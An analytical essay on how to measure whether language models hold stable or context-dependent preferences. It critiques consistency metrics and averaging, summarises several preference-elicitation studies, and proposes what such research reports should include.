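GPT said that sacrificing one life to save five was acceptable. It chose to swerve a car when swerving would hit one person but not when it would hit two, and Gu and colleagues counted the second choice as a deviation. A strict utilitarian would swerve both times, but GPT had agreed only to trade one life for five, so it didn't contradict itself. It may have a conditional preference with a limit on how many people it will sacrifice.

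GPT's explanation doesn't support that reading, though. The stated objection was to actively harming people who were not otherwise at risk, which applies equally to one person and two. Asking about sacrificing one life to save three and two lives to save ten, in several wordings, would show whether there is a stable limit.

The case of Peter and Kate is less favourable to the model. Both are attractive and earn $80,000 a year. GPT had Peter choose a very attractive woman who earns $70,000 over an average-looking one who earns $90,000, but had Kate choose an average-looking man who earns more over a very attractive one who earns less. Its explanation for Kate's choice, compatibility and financial stability, would apply equally to Peter. If the task is to guess what a woman would choose, the name is evidence, although a guess isn't a preference. If the task is to choose for somebody with these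 looks and this income, the name gives the model no reason to switch.

Some scenarios don't test the stated principle. GPT agreed that pay should depend on contribution. Gu and colleagues then asked why a coworker who contributes 5 percent less insists on equal bonuses, and GPT chose self-interest. When "you" were the one insisting, GPT chose the difficulty of measuring performance. Neither answer is an opinion about how to pay people, though together they look like a double standard about motives.

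Gu and colleagues also report the KL divergence, and take GPT's higher average (0.697 against 0.424 for Gemini) as a sign of deeper changes in its internal reasoning. But they calculate it from the same two shares as the deviation, so it adds no information about the model's reasoning. They also add an arbitrary constant, 0.001, to the stated share to avoid dividing by zero, and this constant sets the measure's maximum at log₁₀(1/0.001) = 3. One of GPT's 23 scores is at this maximum.

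The paper also tested a third model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but left it out of the comparison because it stayed neutral on 84 percent of the general questions. The paper suggests that this neutrality may be evasive, but it may instead be the model's way of answering "it depends".

Gu and colleagues accept that responding to context isn't bad in itself, but they worry about it in fields like legal judgment. I think their worry is slightly misplaced in law. A judge should reach the same verdict in similar cases and may reach different ones when the facts differ, so the worry should be about shifts that no relevant fact explains.

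### Averages that describe no context

System A picks "short" 90 percent of the time on code reviews and 10 percent of the time on each of the other three tasks, so its average of 30 percent doesn't match its rate on any task. The average also depends on the mix of prompts. If 80 percent of a company's requests are code reviews, A will pick "short" 74 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). If 10 percent are, it will do so 18 percent of the time.

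Averaging can also make strong preferences look like indifference. If a system chooses "short" at a rate of 0.9 in two tasks and 0.1 in the other two, its average is 0.5, the same as for a system with no preference about length. Averaging over the order of the options is sensible because the order usually gives no reason to choose differently, but averaging over tasks hides the differences between tasks that make a preference conditional.

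### Robust in one context

Mazeika and colleagues summarised each model's preferences in a single ranking. Their method assigns every outcome a bell-shaped distribution of utilities, with mean μ and variance σ², and predicts the probability that the model picks outcome x over outcome y:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ converts its input into a probability between 0 and 1, and gives 0.5 when the means are equal. With 500 outcomes, there are 1,000 numbers to fit, and Mazeika and colleagues used 20 answers for each of 8,965 pairs. On pairs held back from the fitting, the fitted ranking predicted 92.0 percent of GPT-4o's preferences, compared with 50.3 percent for a simulated system that answered at random.

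They checked how well the utilities held up for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini when they changed the prompts in five ways:

- They translated the questions into six other languages.
- They changed the capitalisation, punctuation and spacing, and added typos.
- They rephrased the question.
- They used different labels for the options, such as "Red" and "Blue".
- They put the question after long extracts from software projects.

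The utilities from different versions of the question correlated strongly. But a correlation over hundreds of outcomes, ranging from an asteroid impact to a new kayak, is weak evidence that preferences between similarly valued outcomes are stable. Suppose utilities are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and two versions correlate at 0.95. If two outcomes are 0.2 apart in one version, their order will flip in the other about a third of the time.

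Mazeika and colleagues used the software extracts because they had nothing to do with the questions, so stable answers show only that irrelevant text didn't disturb the models. The test doesn't show how the models would respond to a relevant fact, for example that the person choosing between a car and $3,000 already owns two cars. A model that changed its answer in that case might have a sensible conditional preference, and one that didn't might have failed to take the fact into account.

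If a researcher ran the four wording checks on System A only during code reviews, the system would pass all of them. The researcher might then report a stable preference for short answers, even though the preference disappears when somebody asks about an essay. Whether a context is irrelevant also depends on the question. Software extracts probably don't matter to a choice between a kayak and a horse, but they may matter a lot to a choice between short and long answers.

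In another experiment, Mazeika and colleagues changed a model's ranking with a single sentence telling it to answer as a particular politician. The rankings for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at 0.13. This shift shouldn't count as instability, because the model was following instructions. But the ranking from the plain prompt describes only the model's choices under that prompt, and Trhlik and colleagues have shown that embedding a question in a different task can also shift preferences.

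In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) wanted a model's values to change when it played Gandalf, but not because it had just been chatting about chess. They simulated conversations about grammar, jokes, poems, history and chess, then gave each model a questionnaire about values. Without a role to play, the most stable of the 21 models, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, had value rankings that correlated at 0.84 across topics, compared with 0.17 for the base version of LLaMA-2 70B. These models are old now, but the results show that robustness to unrelated text varies too much between models to assume it without a test.

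### Sensitivity as an excuse

A researcher who expects context to matter can make the opposite mistake and explain away every shift. Gu and colleagues suggest that a small change in a scenario leads a model to infer a different guiding principle. That may be right, but an observer can find a principle to fit any choice after the fact, just as redescribing the options can make any chooser look consistent. GPT supplied such a principle for its own choice when it credited Kate with a concern for compatibility.

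Mazeika and colleagues give a better reason for excusing a shift in their account of order effects. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option was listed as A. They interpreted this as indifference. If they were right, the order effect should disappear when one option is clearly better, and it did. GPT-4o chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000 and the car in both orders when it was $1,000.

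The same excuse does not apply to Gemma 4's immediate answers in Foster's game, which followed the order of the actions even when one action had a much larger prize.

### Training a distinction away

If developers used a consistency score as a training target, the easiest way for a model to improve would be to give the same answer everywhere. Systems A and C would both reach 100 percent by always picking "long", which would change four of each system's sixteen answers. In C, this would remove an arbitrary response to one wording, but in A it would remove the short code reviews, which the developer may well have wanted to keep.

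Pooling people's preferences across contexts could do similar damage. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, using the loss:

−p log P(x) − (1 − p) log P(y)

Here p is the share of simulated citizens who prefer x to y, and P is the model's probability of choosing each option. The loss is lowest when P(x) equals p. Suppose all citizens want short code reviews and long essay comments, and a developer pools the two tasks in equal numbers to get one target for "short or long?". The target is 0.5, so the model learns to choose short and long equally often in both tasks, which no citizen wanted.

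It is safer to train for agreement only between prompts that pose the same choice. System A would then keep its preference for short code reviews, and the rate at which it chooses them might rise from 0.9 towards 1, while System C would lose its bias towards the letter A. The developer still has to decide beforehand which prompts pose the same choice, and training would build any mistake in that decision into the model.

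Even this training can create a preference where there was none if the model has to pick one of two options. An indifferent model that always answers "A" would have to learn to choose the same option, either the car or the $3,000, in both orders. Allowing "no preference" as an answer prevents this, although models may then use it to avoid awkward questions.

### Do varying answers show that there is no desire?

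A low consistency score can also lead to a more sweeping conclusion:

1. A desire must be stable.
2. This system's answers vary.
3. So this system has no desires.

A passing wish to swim when the moon rises is a desire, even if it is gone in an hour. The first premise is reasonable only if it means that a desire, while it lasts, doesn't change with differences that give no reason to choose differently. Variation therefore counts against a desire only if it occurs where the desire applies.

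System A's desire is for brevity in code reviews, so its long comments on essays don't count against that desire. The relevant evidence is the code review row of the table, where all four rates are 0.9. If those rates had been 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1, the second premise would support the conclusion, at least for desires about the length of code reviews.

System C's lack of a stable preference about length wouldn't show that it has no desires at all. It might still have a stable preference about something else, so researchers have to check each topic separately, as Hung's contrasting results for human oversight and weight deletion suggest.

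Random variation between identical runs is weaker evidence still, since somebody who orders coffee on nine mornings out of ten presumably likes coffee.

A model's answers can vary a lot between conditions and still fit together well within each one. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) gave six models a 57-item values questionnaire 300 times for each type of prompt. With a plain prompt, the answers didn't resemble those of a human population. When the prompt told the model to answer as a person who emphasises a particular value, such as obeying rules, the answers closely mirrored human patterns, in which people who value one thing tend to value related things. Playing a person with a value isn't the same as having it, but a score that pooled all the roles would miss the structure within each one.

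### Can there be too many conditions?

A critic can reply that adding conditions can make any desire look stable. If we allow System B one condition for each of its four exceptions, it has four conditional desires, and the critic can ask why we should accept System A's but not B's.

The earlier tests still distinguish the two systems. A code review can be a reason to be brief, while word order usually can't, and only A's condition predicts answers to new prompts.

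The number of conditions matters less than whether they share an explanation. A reviewer might be brief except with beginners, security flaws, unfamiliar languages and code about to go into a medical device. That is as many exceptions as B has, but a single desire to give readers what they need without wasting their time explains them all. We could use that desire to predict a fifth exception, such as code that the reader has to explain to a court.

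The critic has a point about the cases in between, because no obvious number of unexplained exceptions marks the line between a conditional desire and a set of separate habits. A researcher can still report how many conditions the description needs and how well it predicts new answers, and leave the borderline cases undecided.

### Do measured preferences predict behaviour?

If models' preferences were only artefacts of particular questions, they shouldn't predict what models do elsewhere. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the painting with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. This is some evidence that the preferences are more than artefacts, but the test measured only what models said they would do.

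Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, went further with five frontier models, whose names they withheld. They measured each model's preferences among 72 possible recipients of donations by asking about all 2,556 pairs, and had the models rank 36 of the recipients directly. The two rankings correlated at 0.91 to 0.92. The researchers then started separate conversations in which users wanted help:

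- **Advice.** When users asked which of two recipients to donate to, the models' recommendations correlated with their preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. Advice on dividing $100,000 among 36 recipients correlated at 0.80 to 0.91.
- **Refusals.** All five models refused to recommend a donation more often when they liked the recipients less.
- **Reading questions.** Users said that correct answers would earn money for a recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one tended to do slightly worse, and two showed no clear difference. For the model with the strongest link, accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between the most and least preferred recipients.
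- **Longer tasks.** The researchers found no effect on multi-step research tasks and hacking exercises, but they compared only the five most and five least preferred recipients, so they could have missed a small one.

The advice results are strong evidence that models' preferences don't vanish as soon as the question changes. The evidence is a little weaker than the correlations suggest, because "which do you prefer?" and "which should I donate to?" are similar questions. The second prompt also acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences.

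These preferences may apply only when the model is giving advice, or a stronger drive to be helpful may outweigh them when there is a question to answer correctly. In either case, a researcher who demanded the same effect in every task would call them inconsistent. Slama and colleagues suggest that helpfulness training may suppress the preferences, or that the preferences may be shallow associations with little influence on behaviour. If helpfulness outweighs the preferences, they should have more effect on other tasks when it isn't clear what would help the user, whereas preferences that apply only to advice should have no effect on those tasks even then.

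Model D doesn't fit either account well. It more often refused to give advice for recipients it liked less, but during the reading questions it more often refused for recipients it liked more. It might have a different disposition in each task, or it might have reacted to something in the wording of the competition. Testing it with a second description of the competition would help separate these explanations.

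### What a report should contain

Readers can't tell a conditional preference from an unstable one unless a report includes:

- the contexts, the descriptions of each, the wordings, and which context appeared with which wording
- the features that the researcher decided beforehand could give a reason to choose differently, and whose reasons these are
- the number of runs, the temperature, and the difference between repeated runs of the same prompt
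- the choice rate for every combination of context and wording, including refusals and neutral answers
- how well the description predicted answers to new wordings and contexts
- whether the system behaved in line with its answers when it did the task

For the three imaginary systems, splitting the consistency score would already help a great deal. The researcher can calculate it separately for pairs of prompts that share a task and for pairs that share a wording:

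| System | All pairs | Same task, different wording | Same wording, different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 100% | 50% |
| B | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| C | 60% | 50% | 100% |

The three systems now look different. A system that always picks "long" would score 100 percent in every column, so the report also needs the choice rates.
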